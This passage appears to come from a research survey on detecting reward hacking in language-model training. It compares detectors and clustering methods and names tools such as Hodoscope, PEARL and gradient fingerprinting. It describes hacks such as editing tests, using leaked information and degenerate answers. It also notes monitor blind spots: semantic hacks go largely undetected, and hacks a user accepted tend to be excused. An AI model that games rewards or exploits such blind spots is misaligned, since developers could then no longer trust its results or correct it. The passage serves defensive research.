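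The detectors recognised mechanical hacks, such as editing the tests, much better than semantic ones, which depend on meaning and context, such as using leaked information. Scores for naming the type of hack were between 0.6 and 0.95 for mechanical hacks and between 0.0 and 0.4 for semantic ones. Detectors also tended to excuse a hack if the user in the transcript had accepted the result. The models date from late 2025 or earlier, and hacks written on request may differ from those that emerge in training.

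All the detectors were better at naming hacks when 90% of the transcripts in a group were honest than when 25% were. This is a problem for clustering, which deliberately groups similar hacks together and can leave few honest transcripts for comparison. A developer could add responses to the same prompts from early in training, before the hack became common.

### Hacks that appear only in the responses

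Clustering prompts can't isolate a hack that works on every prompt, such as answering only "Thought Process:", because reward then rises in every cluster. The developer needs to cluster the rollouts instead.

Responses differ mainly because the questions differ, so the developer again has to subtract something. One option is the average embedding of all the responses to the same prompt, which leaves only how each response differs from the others. But this fails when all the responses use the hack, because the subtraction then removes it. Subtracting the average response from an early checkpoint avoids this:

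$$\tilde z_i=z_i-\bar z^{\,\text{early}}_{x(i)}$$

Here $x(i)$ is the prompt that response $i$ answers. The developer can then track each cluster's average reward and its share of the responses. The share matters because a habit such as mentioning goblins can spread without changing the reward.

A single word or action barely changes the embedding of a long response, so it may be better to cluster smaller pieces. *Taxi* (2026) clusters the individual steps of AI agents and describes five failures in real use found this way. In one of them, agents kept trying to use a tool that wasn't installed. They often completed the task by other means, so the outcomes looked normal, but their identical failed attempts formed a cluster that revealed the missing tool.

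*Hodoscope* (2026) also looks for patterns in agents' actions without a list of known misbehaviours. Its developers note that two related tools, Docent and Inspect Scout, require the investigator to have a particular behaviour in mind. With Hodoscope, a person judges whether the patterns show a real problem, and the developers measure success by how many actions a reviewer has to read before finding one.

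Tools built to find failures can discard the clusters that contain hacks. *PEARL* (2026) clusters an agent's recent decisions during reinforcement learning, comparing branches with lower and higher reward. It drops any cluster of failures that resembles a cluster of successes. This is sensible if the reward is right, but a successful hack earns high reward, so it would be grouped with the successes.

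*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) describes the method most similar to influence embeddings for language models. It clusters rollouts by their gradients, the direction in which each rollout would move the model's weights. K-means divides the rollouts into two clusters, and a language model labels each cluster after reading its 16 most typical members. At every training step tested, the cluster labelled as honest contained a larger share of honest rollouts than the other cluster.

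Gradients suit this purpose because rollouts with similar gradients reinforce each other, which is how the shared wrong answer spread between prompts in the multiplication experiment. But they take more compute than text embeddings, and two clusters can separate hacking from honest work but not one hack from another.
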